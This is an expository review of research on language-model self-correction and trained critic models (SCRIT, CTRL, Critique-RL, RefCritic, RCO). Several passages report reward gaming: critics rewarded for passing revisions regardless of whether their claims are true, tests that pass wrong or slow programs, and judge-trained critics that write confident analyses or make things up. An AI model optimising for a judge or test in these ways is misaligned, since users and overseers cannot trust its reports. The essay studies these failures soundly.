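Several early papers reported that models gave better answers after reviewing their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never had a chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The researchers tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions per set, but accuracy fell in nearly every experiment without the key. They think this happened because models can't reliably judge whether their own reasoning is correct.

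*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction works with neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, but Huang and colleagues had already tried several prompts at temperature zero with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 and found no improvement. In RealCritic, five conventional models lost 1.8 to 5.1 points by criticising their own answers, and only o1-mini gained, from 59.3% to 62.6%. Even that gain is doubtful, because o1-mini scored 20.1% on the college mathematics set before revision, about half of what every other model scored, so some of its first answers may just have been in the wrong format.

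A later paper, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), expresses the change in accuracy after revision in terms of three quantities: the initial accuracy a, the share R of wrong answers that the revision corrects, and the share H of right answers that it makes wrong.

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

Review raises accuracy only if R/H is greater than a/(1 − a), where R is the share of wrong answers it repairs, H is the share of right answers it spoils, and a is the accuracy before review. At 50% accuracy, R only has to exceed H, but at GPT-4's 95.5% it has to be more than 21 times as high. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy even if it reviews its work quite well. Zhang tested 29 open models, though not all of them on every task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B,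 a weak solver, rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, although it spoiled 19.1% of the answers it had got right.

How easily the model can check an answer also matters. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains in logic puzzles that ask for values that make a formula true, which a model can check by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, the five models gained between 1 and 7 points, and only two of the gains were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues did not test whether a majority vote would have made better use of the extra computation. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, a vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a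 debate between copies of the model that used the same number of answers.

A critique can also make a revision worse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its errors when asked to reconsider, but 15.5% when it was also given its own guess about where the error was. The strongest of the three models tested, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, probably because the errors a good model still makes are harder for it to repair.

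Models are worse at correcting errors in their own text, but attributing an error to someone else doesn't help much if the model doesn't know that the step is wrong. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. On average, the 14 open models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. But when Tsui took errors the models had made naturally and showed them as if they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that internal feedback can't identify information the model lacks. SCRIT supplies some of that information during training through the reference solution.

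### How much the reference adds

Tang and colleagues compared three ways of writing the critiques, using the same problems and solutions. Averaged over the three correction tests, the untrained model scored 53.0%. Training on critiques written with a reference solution raised this to 58.3%. The score reached 56.8% after the first 10,000 examples and was still rising slowly at 170,000. When the critiques were written without a reference solution, the score levelled off at about 55.1%, and the F1 score rose only from 37.8 to 38.7.

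In the third method, the model inserted an error into a correct solution and then criticised the result. This lowered the score to 49.0%, below that of the untrained model. The critic knew what was wrong, but the inserted errors were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. OpenAI's CriticGPT avoided this problem by having people insert the errors. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains two copies of a model against each other, so that one learns to produce errors that are hard for the other to detect.

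Checking the corrections also helps, mostly with locating errors. With 10,000 examples, leaving out the check lowered the F1 score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2, slightly below the untrained model's 37.8. Correction accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 56.0%. With this amount of data, the reference solution alone improved the model's corrections but not its ability to find the faulty step.

These comparisons show that critiques written with a reference make better training data. They don't show that the model needs the solution to the particular problem, because the reference prompt also makes it analyse the mathematics before it judges. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested this point in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that is given a worked solution. When the solution was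 to a different problem, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 28.5% to 55.8%, compared with 45.0% when the solution was to the same problem.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that much of a small Qwen model's improvement remained when the frozen copy saw no solution. Showing it a polished solution added 1.3 points, but that gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of reference tested. The frozen copy could reason at length while the student answered directly, which may explain why it was useful even without a solution.

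These students learned to solve problems, and a critic probably benefits more from knowing the right answer. Even so, SCRIT lacks the obvious control of critiques written with the solution to a different problem in view.

Training with the solution in view can also harm a model. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied self-distillation to five models that reason at length before answering, and all five got worse. The accuracy of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Using a larger teacher instead raised it to 39.2%, but when that teacher also saw the solution, the student ended at 35.0%. The trained models expressed less doubt, checked their work less and backtracked less often. A teacher that already has the answer has little use for these habits, but a student without it needs them, as does a critic. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct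 is not a reasoning model of this kind, so we can't tell from SCRIT's results whether its method would damage one.

### "Without any external supervision"

Tang and colleagues describe SCRIT as a cycle that runs "without any external supervision". No person or stronger critic writes the critiques, but correct answers determine at the start which solutions can serve as references. They acknowledge that SCRIT needs reference solutions, and argue that it still counts as scalable oversight because it doesn't need correct critiques.

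The answers come mostly from another model. The original solutions in the problem collection, NuminaMath, were unreliable, so Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model, solve the problems using tools. They kept the answers that a reward model scored highly. People checked 100 of these and found about 85% correct. The specialised model is somewhat better at mathematics than SCRIT's base model. In RealCritic, it solved 86.9% of the MATH problems, and the base model solved 82.5%.

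The reference solutions come from the seven other models. Tang and colleagues say that these models' outputs involve no supervision because they are only inputs for the critic. But a correct solution from another model can give the critic an argument it would not have found itself. SCRIT is therefore evidence that a model can become a better critic without copying a better critic, but not that it can do so without outside information.

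The final check relies entirely on the 72B model's judgement of the correction, made without the reference solution. In the DeepCritic experiments, the same model located the first error in only 40% of flawed solutions, so many bad corrections probably pass. The check can also reject good ones. Suppose the model systematically treats the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as true. With the reference in view, it may recognise the error and write a sound correction. When it checks that correction without the reference, it may make the same mistake and reject the correct step, which would remove the critique from the training data.

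### Hard problems drop out

The share of critiques that pass the check falls from 91.8% on GSM8K to 27.1% on olympiad problems. If equal numbers of critiques from each were checked, only 23% of those that passed would be on olympiad problems. The pass rate also falls from 91.7% to 15.5% as the solvers go from giving one answer to giving seven different ones. The 91.7% figure is puzzling, since a problem with only one answer should not have had both right and wrong solutions. Some of the sorting may have been faulty. Before the check, Tang and colleagues had already dropped every problem that none of the seven models solved.

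The same thing happens when developers filter solutions instead of critiques. *DART-Math* (2024) found that one widely used dataset had lost more than half of its most difficult problems because it kept only correct answers. The paper also found that, with enough attempts, models could correctly answer more than 99% of the problems in a standard test. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore gives unsolved problems more attempts in each round, for example 2, then 10, then 100. SCRIT could write more critiques of hard solutions in the same way. But it relies on a model's judgment to check critiques, which can be wrong, so more attempts would also give bad critiques more chances to pass.

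It isn't clear that harder data would have helped. In a trial with 10,000 examples, choosing problems on which the solvers mostly agreed gave an F1 score of 42.3, compared with 38.1 for problems on which they disagreed most. Critiques of the harder problems were probably wrong more often. *HS-STaR* (2025), which trains models to solve problems, found that problems at the edge of the model's ability were more useful than easier or harder ones. Despite the filter, SCRIT did improve on the hard problems in Omni-MATH, where its F1 score rose from 20.0 to 27.8, though o1-mini scored 38.6.

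Tang and colleagues also repeated the procedure, using the trained critic to write and check the next round's critiques. Correction accuracy and F1 both rose in each of three rounds, but the paper shows these gains only in a graph, and three rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would continue. In each round, the student learns from critiques that the current model writes with a reference solution in view, so it has less to learn as its unaided critiques approach the aided ones. The improvement can continue only if a better critic also makes better use of references or checks corrections more accurately.

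Research on self-trained solvers gives reasons to doubt that SCRIT would keep improving over repeated rounds. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that, with one method of having models check their own answers, the benefit of selecting the better answers fell almost to zero after the first round. *DAST* (2025) reports that each round of filtering tilts the data further towards easy questions. SCRIT may improve for longer because its references provide outside information that those solvers lacked. But the solutions it criticises are collected only once, so later rounds add no problems beyond those the seven solvers could already solve.

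## CTRL and Critique-RL: critics rewarded when the revised answer is right

SCRIT keeps a critique only if the model that wrote it approves the corrected solution, so the model's systematic errors affect what it learns. Computer programs can be checked more reliably by running them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to train CTRL, a critic of programs. CTRL earns a reward when a generator revises its program in response to the critique and the new version passes a set of tests. DeepCritic was rewarded for naming the right step, whatever else its critique contained, while CTRL's reward depends on everything in the critique that affects the revision.

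### How CTRL learns to criticise programs

CTRL's critic and generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, and only the critic is trained. The 18,820 training problems come from TACO, a collection of competitive programming problems with tests. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict, and the prompt instructs the critic not to write the solution itself.

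The first stage works like SCRIT, but with test results in place of a reference solution. The generator writes a program, Xie and colleagues run it on the tests, and they give the critic a hint that depends on the outcome. If the program passes every test, the hint is that it is correct and needs only brief praise. If it fails every test, the hint is to recommend starting over. If it passes some tests, the critic sees an input that the program got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashes, the critic sees the error message. Once the critic has written a critique with the hint, Xie and colleagues fine-tune it to write the same critique without the hint.

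This stage achieved little on CodeContests, a test set of 165 competitive programming problems. The generator's first programs solved 13 of them, or 7.88%. Critiques from the untrained model raised the pass rate to 11.76% when it could see the test results, but only to 8.36% when it could not. Training it to imitate the better-informed critiques left the pass rate without test results at 8.36%. The trained critic helped the generator fix more wrong programs, but revisions now broke more than a third of the programs that had been correct. Perhaps the critic had learned to recommend starting over but could not tell, without test results, which programs needed it.

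The second stage is reinforcement learning. Let z stand for a problem together with the generator's first program. The critic writes critique c with probability Q_θ(c | z), and the generator answers with a revised program y with probability π(y | z, c). The reward r(y) is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic's weights θ to maximise

J(θ) = E_z [ Σ_c Q_θ(c | z) Σ_y π(y | z, c) r(y) ]

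which is the average chance that a revision passes. Nothing in the formula measures whether the critique is true.

This reward is noisy because it depends on chance both when the critic writes and when the generator revises. Suppose half of the critiques of a program are good and lead to a passing revision 30% of the time, while the other half are bad and do so 10% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its variance is 0.16. Randomness in the revisions accounts for 0.15 of that, and the difference between good and bad critiques for only 0.01. A good critique and a bad one get the same reward 66% of the time, and the bad one gets a higher reward 7% of the time. Xie and colleagues describe the variance of the training signal as proportional to the number of possible programs times the number of possible critiques. That is only a rough guide, because the variance of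 a reward of 0 or 1 is limited no matter how many programs and critiques are possible.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, a common training algorithm that uses a second network to predict the reward from the text so far, but the predictions were unstable. They think this is because a critique works or fails as a whole, so the network could not learn which parts had earned the reward. They switched to GRPO, which needs no such network and, as in DeepCritic, scores each critique against the others in a group of eight. The generator revises the program once for each critique. Because the critiques in a group are all of the same program, differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the comparison, but chance variation in the generator's revisions still does.

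### Repairing wrong answers and sparing right ones

Xie and colleagues use a simple model to explain when repeated criticism pays. It uses the two rates from Zhang's formula for self-correction: R, the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and H, the share of right answers that it spoils. If a share p_n of the answers is right after n rounds, then

p_{n+1} = (1 − H) p_n + R (1 − p_n)

and after many rounds the share approaches R / (R + H), wherever it started. A strong critic in their simulation spares 90% of right answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones. Starting from 10% correct, one round gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%, and the long-run figure is 75%. A weak critic spares 70% and repairs 15%, which gives 20.5% after one round and 33% in the long run. As in self-correction, a good generator can lose accuracy: with the strong critic's rates, one that began at 85% would sink towards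 75%.

The table gives the pass rates on CodeContests. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Critic | Qwen generator, one round | Qwen generator, five rounds | GPT-4o generator, one round | GPT-4o generator, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | 7.88 | 20.61 | 20.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 8.36 | 9.21 | 20.24 | 19.52 |
| The same after the first stage | 8.36 | not given | not given | not given |
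| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 | 20.97 | 20.61 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 | 23.03 | 25.45 |

After one round, CTRL's critiques were as useful as those the untrained model wrote when it could see the test results (11.76% in both cases). Reinforcement learning thus gave the critic the same benefit without showing it the results at test time, which training it to copy critiques had failed to do.

CTRL also beat GPT-4o, but by less than two problems out of 165 after one round, and only because its critiques spoiled fewer right programs. Revisions based on GPT-4o's critiques repaired programs on 4.85% of all problems and spoiled them on 2.06%, compared with 4.73% and 0.85% for CTRL's. By the formula, both critics repair about 5% of wrong programs, but GPT-4o's critiques spoil 26% of right ones and CTRL's spoil 11%. The long-run pass rates would then be 17% for GPT-4o and 32% for CTRL, so the lead should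 widen with more rounds.

The gap did widen, to about six problems after five rounds, but both critics did worse than the formula predicts. With constant rates, CTRL would have reached a pass rate of 22.0% and GPT-4o 15.4%. They probably fell short because the easiest repairs come first, so R falls from round to round. CTRL's results are consistent with this, as its pass rate rose by 3.9 points in the first round, 2.4 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

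The results with GPT-4o as the generator matter more for supervision, because there the critic is weaker than the model it critiques. GPT-4o's score did not improve after five rounds of its own criticism. With CTRL's criticism, the score rose from 20.61% to 25.45%, or about eight more problems solved. CTRL's training did not include GPT-4o's programs.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent programming problems, the training seems instead to have made the critic slightly less useful to GPT-4o. GPT-4o passed 32.32% unaided and 34.11% after five rounds with CTRL, but 35.18% with its own critiques and 35.54% with those of the untrained Qwen model. The percentages correspond to a set of about 112 problems, so the gaps amount to one or two problems and could be noise. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises, five rounds with CTRL raised GPT-4o's score only from 77.67% to 77.94%.

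Before the weaker critic was trained, five rounds of its critiques lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by about a point on CodeContests and 1.6 points on MBPP+, but raised it on LiveCodeBench. Xie and colleagues also tested untrained Qwen models of three sizes, with critics that could see the test results. They conclude that critics weaker than their generators typically make things worse, but their figures only partly support this. The 7B critic reduced the number of problems the 14B generator solved by 9% and made no difference to the 32B generator, while the 14B critic helped the 32B generator solve 30% more. Each generator initially solved only about ten problems, so a 9% change is a single problem.

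### What passing the tests does not reward

A sample critique from Xie and colleagues shows how little the reward depends on whether the critic's claims are true. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The generator's program counts the substrings with at most k zeros, counts those with at most k ones, and adds the two numbers, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. For the string 01 with k = 1, the program returns 6, although the string has only three substrings.

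CTRL's critique mentions the overlap, which is the real error. But it also wrongly objects that the program fails to consider every substring, and it recommends looping over all substrings and checking each one. A program written that way would give right answers, so the critique would earn the full reward. But that program would be much slower than one that kept the original method and subtracted the overlap.

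Slower programs were a general side effect of CTRL's critiques. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of the Qwen generator's first programs ran out of time. Revision with GPT-4o's critiques lowered the share to 8.93%, while revision with CTRL's raised it to 16.61%. CTRL's critiques still led to slightly more passing programs than GPT-4o's did (33.21% against 32.32%). The tests used in training may have encouraged the slowness. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *CodeContests+* that a language model wrote TACO's test inputs directly, a method that can produce only small inputs. A slow program can pass small tests and then time out on large ones, so training would have done little to discourage CTRL from recommending slow methods.

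CTRL also rewards the verdict only through its effect on the generator. Xie and colleagues found that the F1 score of CTRL's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage, where the critic learned from critiques written with the test results in view. Reinforcement learning then added only half a point, although it accounted for all of the improvement in revisions. CTRL could also judge answers in other subjects to some extent. On JudgeBench, where a judge must pick the better of two GPT-4o answers about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, CTRL was right 64.3% of the time, about as often as some stronger general models.

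### Too cautious or too eager

*Critique-RL* investigates why the critic's verdicts stop improving under such rewards. The researchers trained a 3B critic on GSM8K with three rewards based on the answer key. The first gives 1 for a correct revision and 0 otherwise. The second gives the change in correctness, which is +1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one and 0 if nothing changes. The third favours corrections, giving 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one right.

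Rewarding the critic for correct revisions, or for the change in correctness, made it too cautious. Its critiques encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone, so the generator spoiled fewer right answers but corrected hardly any more wrong ones. Giving extra reward for corrections made the critic too eager. The generator corrected more wrong answers, but the critiques still led it to abandon right ones. Under each of the three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on one group of answers, right or wrong, and got worse on the other.

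The first two rewards had the same effect, as expected. They differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critic can't influence, so on average they push the critic's weights in the same direction. *ReCrit* (2026) points out a related weakness of rewarding only the final answer, since an answer the model repaired gets no more reward than one that was right all along. It uses a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes (repaired, spoiled, kept right and still wrong), but it trains the model that receives the criticism instead of the critic.

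These rewards change how readily the critic objects. Suppose an objection leads the generator to repair a wrong answer 30% of the time and to spoil a right one 50% of the time, while approval leaves the answer unchanged. If the critic gets 1 for every correct revision, it should object only when it gives the answer less than a 37.5% chance of being right. If it gets 1 for a repair and 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, it should object whenever that chance is below 75%. The reward thus sets the threshold for objecting, but it trains the critic only indirectly to tell right answers from wrong ones, a skill the critic must improve to do better on both kinds at once.

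Critique-RL therefore rewards the verdict directly, which costs nothing extra because the answer key has already marked the first answer. In the first stage, after some fine-tuning on example critiques, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. In the second stage the reward for one critique is

r = r_refine + β₁ r_dis − β₂ KL

Here r_refine is 1 if the revised answer is right, r_dis is the first stage's reward for the verdict, and KL measures how far the critic has moved since the end of the first stage. The KL penalty keeps the critic from forgetting how to judge answers while it learns to give advice. The paper gives the weight β₁ as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix, where it reports that small changes in the weights make little difference.

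The researchers compared the method with others on the MATH competition problems, using a 7B critic and a 7B generator. They first fine-tuned the generator to follow critiques, then kept it fixed.

| Training of the 7B critic | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 45.74% |
| Copying example critiques | 67.59% | 51.84% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on its own successful critiques | 69.71% | 54.06% |
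| CTRL's reward | 71.42% | 53.86% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 85.20% | 58.40% |

CTRL's reward raised verdict accuracy by less than 4 points over copying, while Critique-RL raised it by nearly 18. Revision accuracy rose by 2 points with CTRL's reward and 6.6 with Critique-RL. CTRL's reward also did no better than the much simpler method of repeatedly fine-tuning the critic on its own critiques that had led to right answers. However, the researchers tested their own version of CTRL, using a small model and mathematics problems instead of a 32B model and code. They also report each critic's best result during training, which inflates every method's score, possibly by different amounts.

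Critique-RL's ablations on a 3B critic suggest that using both rewards matters more than their order. Revision accuracy on MATH was 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without the first stage but with the verdict reward kept in the second, and 45.9% with the first stage alone. Running the second stage without the verdict reward and the penalty gave 47.3%. Differences of about a point could be noise, but verdict accuracy fell more clearly, from 82.8% to 77.7%, when the second stage lacked that reward and penalty.

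The researchers also used the same answer key to train the generator directly, without a critic. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 7B generator gave 49.78%. SCoRe, a method that trains a model to correct itself, gave 56.52%, compared with 58.40% for the fixed generator with its trained critic. Answering, criticising and revising take more computation than answering once, but a majority vote over twelve answers from the generator trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 56.75%.

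### Support from a second team

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same method in *RefCritic*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model, after removing those with wrong verdicts or leaked solutions. On the AIME 2025 competition, this raised verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the generator's accuracy rose only from 14.4% without a critic to 15.0% after revision. The verdict accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. If the test answers had the generator's usual accuracy, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues also found that the critiques often located an error without giving usable advice, or reached a correct verdict by faulty reasoning.

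They then rewarded verdicts alone for 600 training steps, which raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. Another 300 steps with an added revision reward raised it to 21.2%, compared with 19.6% for 300 more steps on verdicts alone. On a much larger set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 55.7% with the revision reward and to 53.6% without it. Rewarding verdicts therefore produced a good part of the improvement in revisions, and adding the revision reward raised accuracy about two points more than continuing with verdicts alone.

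RefCritic's revision reward differs from CTRL's in two useful ways. First, the critic can earn it only by calling a wrong answer wrong, so it gets no revision reward for a right answer that stays right. Second, the generator writes eight revisions of each answer, and the reward is the share that are right. In the example with good and bad critiques, averaging over eight revisions would cut the variance due to randomness in the generator's revisions from 0.15 to about 0.02. Scoring each critique this way also takes far more compute, which is why Tang and colleagues left this reward out of the first 600 training steps.

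Later critics combine the two kinds of reward in other ways. *ProCrit* (2026), which deals with sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, rewards its critic for scoring drafts correctly and for giving feedback that improves a frozen model's revision. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) is meant for tasks with partial credit and rewards improvements more when the work is already good. Its reward is the integral of 1/(1 − s + η) over the change in the score s, where η is a small constant. With η close to zero, raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 is rewarded about twelve times as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. This is meant to make the critic look for small faults in nearly correct work, which a plain difference in scores would hardly reward.

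*Critique-RL* also includes a trial on summaries of news articles, which have no answer key. A reward model scored each summary before and after revision, and the critic received a larger reward the closer its own score came to the reward model's. Training reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. The reward model's raw score rose from 19.69 for the first summaries to 20.81 for those revised with the trained critic's feedback, compared with 19.94 with an untrained critic's feedback. The same reward model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the critic may simply have learned what that model scores highly.

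### Limits that do not come from a teacher

No stronger model wrote CTRL's training critiques or judged its revisions. GPT-4o was used only for comparison in these tests, not in the training. In Critique-RL's 3B experiments, an instruction-tuned model of the same size wrote the first critiques, and the rewards came from an answer key. Training can move these critics away from their initial critiques whenever other critiques lead to more right answers, so the ceiling argument, which concerns copying, doesn't apply to them.

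They do have other limits, beginning with the quality of the tests. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran correct and incorrect programs by human contestants on the tests from several collections. TACO's tests rejected only about 84% to 85% of the incorrect programs, and CodeContests' tests rejected 76% to 78%. (*CodeContests-O* (2026) reports 81.52% for CodeContests' tests and 90.89% for its own improved tests.) TACO's tests also rejected 17% of the correct programs on problems that accept more than one answer. Nearly a fifth of TACO's test inputs broke the rules stated in the problem, for instance by exceeding the permitted size.

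Wrong programs seem to pass the tests less often when models wrote them. When Shi and colleagues retested five models' programs with harder inputs, pass rates fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points, so the original tests had passed between 5% and 9% of the wrong programs. Even that error rate could distort training on hard problems. If 12 of 100 revised programs are right and the tests pass 7% of the other 88, about six of the 18 rewards go to critiques that left the program wrong. The critic then learns to recommend whatever passes the tests, and it has no way to learn about a kind of error that they never catch.

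Better tests raise this limit, and models can help to write them. Shi and colleagues built an agent that reads a program and searches for a valid input on which the program fails. Using DeepSeek V3.2, the agent found failing inputs for 64.83% of wrong programs that had passed their original tests, but for only 23.76% when the model could not reason at length first. A failing input is a kind of critique that needs no judge, because it can be checked by running the program and comparing its output with that of a known correct solution. In this study and one by Wang and colleagues, models trained to write programs also did better when improved tests supplied the reward. Neither team trained a critic this way. Answer keys in mathematics leave similar gaps, because a wrong step can still lead to a right final answer.

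The generator also limits the critic, because a critique earns no reward if the generator can't or doesn't act on it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well strong models use nearly ideal advice. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and explained the solver's mistakes without revealing the answer. The solver had up to ten attempts. Detailed advice helped a great deal, raising Llama-4-Maverick to 73.3% on AIME 2024, almost 27 points above its score when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound advice it received, and on AIME even the best models fell 15 to 25 points short.

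Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 still got some problems wrong after ten attempts. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the test, to the solver not using good advice, and most of the rest to bad advice. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. It remains unclear why the solvers didn't use good advice. Neither their confidence in their first answers nor their familiarity with the subject explained it. Pushing them to avoid answers they had already given helped, but didn't eliminate the problem.

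A critic can therefore improve without the revisions improving much. *Critique-RL* paired its 7B critics with a generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. Two-stage training raised verdict accuracy from 24.4% after copying to 51.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 29.8% to 30.4%. A reward based on revisions can't teach the critic to explain faults that its training generator can't repair, even if a better generator or a person could use the explanation. It may also teach phrasing that works on one generator but not another, which would fit CTRL's mixed results with GPT-4o.

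Finally, reinforcement learning can only strengthen critiques that the critic already writes sometimes. As with DeepCritic, the critic learns nothing from a group of eight critiques that all fail. Before training, CTRL's critiques led to a repair for only about 2.5% of wrong programs. At that rate, about four in five groups would contain no success, although the chance varies widely from program to program. The first stage raised the rate to nearly 4%, which may have made it worth doing even though it did not change the overall pass rate.

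Researchers still disagree about whether such training can add abilities that the original model lacked. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4B model whose accuracy on AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. When the original model wrote the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, it recovered 90.5% of the gain. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so training had also narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

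These models solved problems rather than criticising answers, but a critic trained on revisions may change in the same way, by choosing better at a few points among options it already had. It could still keep improving, because each improvement makes further successful critiques likely enough to be sampled and rewarded. When Critique-RL's 3B critic went through both training stages a second time, accuracy after revision on MATH rose from 48.6% to 51.0%.

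## Tasks without a checkable answer: who judges the critique?

When a critic works on programs or sums, developers can use a test or an answer key to check whether its critique helped. They have no such check for an essay, a piece of advice or a written proof, so they have to reward the critic according to a judge's opinion. The judge is usually another language model, sometimes one that works from notes written by people. The critic is no longer copying a teacher, so the ceiling argument doesn't apply to it directly. But training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including mistakes. If the judge gives high marks to long or confident critiques, the critic will learn to write them whether or not they are right.

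### Judging the revision and ignoring the critique

One way to keep the judge from falling for an impressive critique is not to show it the critique. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version of this Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, or RCO. The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the generator writes five revisions from each critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then compares every revision with the original answer, twice, with the order swapped the second time because models tend to favour one position. A revision scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average is the critique's utility:

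CU(c | y₀, x) = P(y ≻ y₀) ≈ (1/M) Σ PS(y_j, y₀)

Here x is the request, y₀ is the original answer, y_j is one of the M = 5 revisions written from critique c, and PS is the score just described. Training moves the critic from its original distribution p towards

p*(c) ∝ p(c) exp(CU(c) / β)

which favours useful critiques without straying far from what the critic wrote before. With β = 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, the odds of a critique with utility 0.9 against one with utility 0.6 rise by a factor of about 20.

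They trained five critics this way on 8,000 answers from five kinds of task: dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. Two of the critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, had learned from GPT-4. For comparison, they trained each critic on Qwen's direct preferences between pairs of critiques. In the final test, GPT-4 compared each revision with the original answer. The table gives the percentage of revisions it preferred, with ties counted as half.

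| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferences between critiques | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Before RCO training, Auto-J and UltraCM were less useful than Llama-2-13B-Chat, a general chat model of the same size and generation. RCO improved all five critics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores rose on every kind of task: from 75.8 to 87.0 in dialogue, 78.4 to 86.0 in summarisation, 82.0 to 94.2 in question answering, 69.8 to 76.2 in mathematics and 73.1 to 78.3 in code.

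Training a critic can go wrong when the judge reads the critique itself. Yu and colleagues found that the critics trained on preferences between critiques wrote richer, more thorough analyses but gave vaguer advice, and sometimes made things up. One described koldskål, a Danish buttermilk dessert, as a sour soup with pickled vegetables. Another criticised a news article instead of the summary it was supposed to criticise.

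People also find revisions easier to judge than critiques. Three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 answers and the resulting revisions. Any two of them agreed on 58.5% to 63% of the critiques but on 73.5% to 79.5% of the revisions. How much they liked a critique was a poor guide to how useful it was. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of an untrained 70B Llama model by 50.5 points (wins minus losses), but to those of the critic trained on critique preferences by only 8.5 points. For the revisions, the two margins were nearly equal, at 19.5 and 20.5 points.

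Judging only the revision doesn't remove every bias. Yu and colleagues controlled for the order of the two answers but not for their length, so the critics may have learned to ask for additions that judge models favor. That can't explain the whole improvement, because RCO also raised the accuracy of revised answers on GSM8K, measured against an answer key, from 58.1% to 71.0% for the 8B critic. On mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, GPT-4's preferences put the trained 8B critic level with the untrained 70B model, but by the answer key the 70B model's critiques were better on both sets, by about five points. The 70B model also led on six of the ten benchmarks with checkable answers, although GPT-4's preferences had put the 8B critic ahead overall (84.3 against 82.2).

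### How good does the judge have to be?

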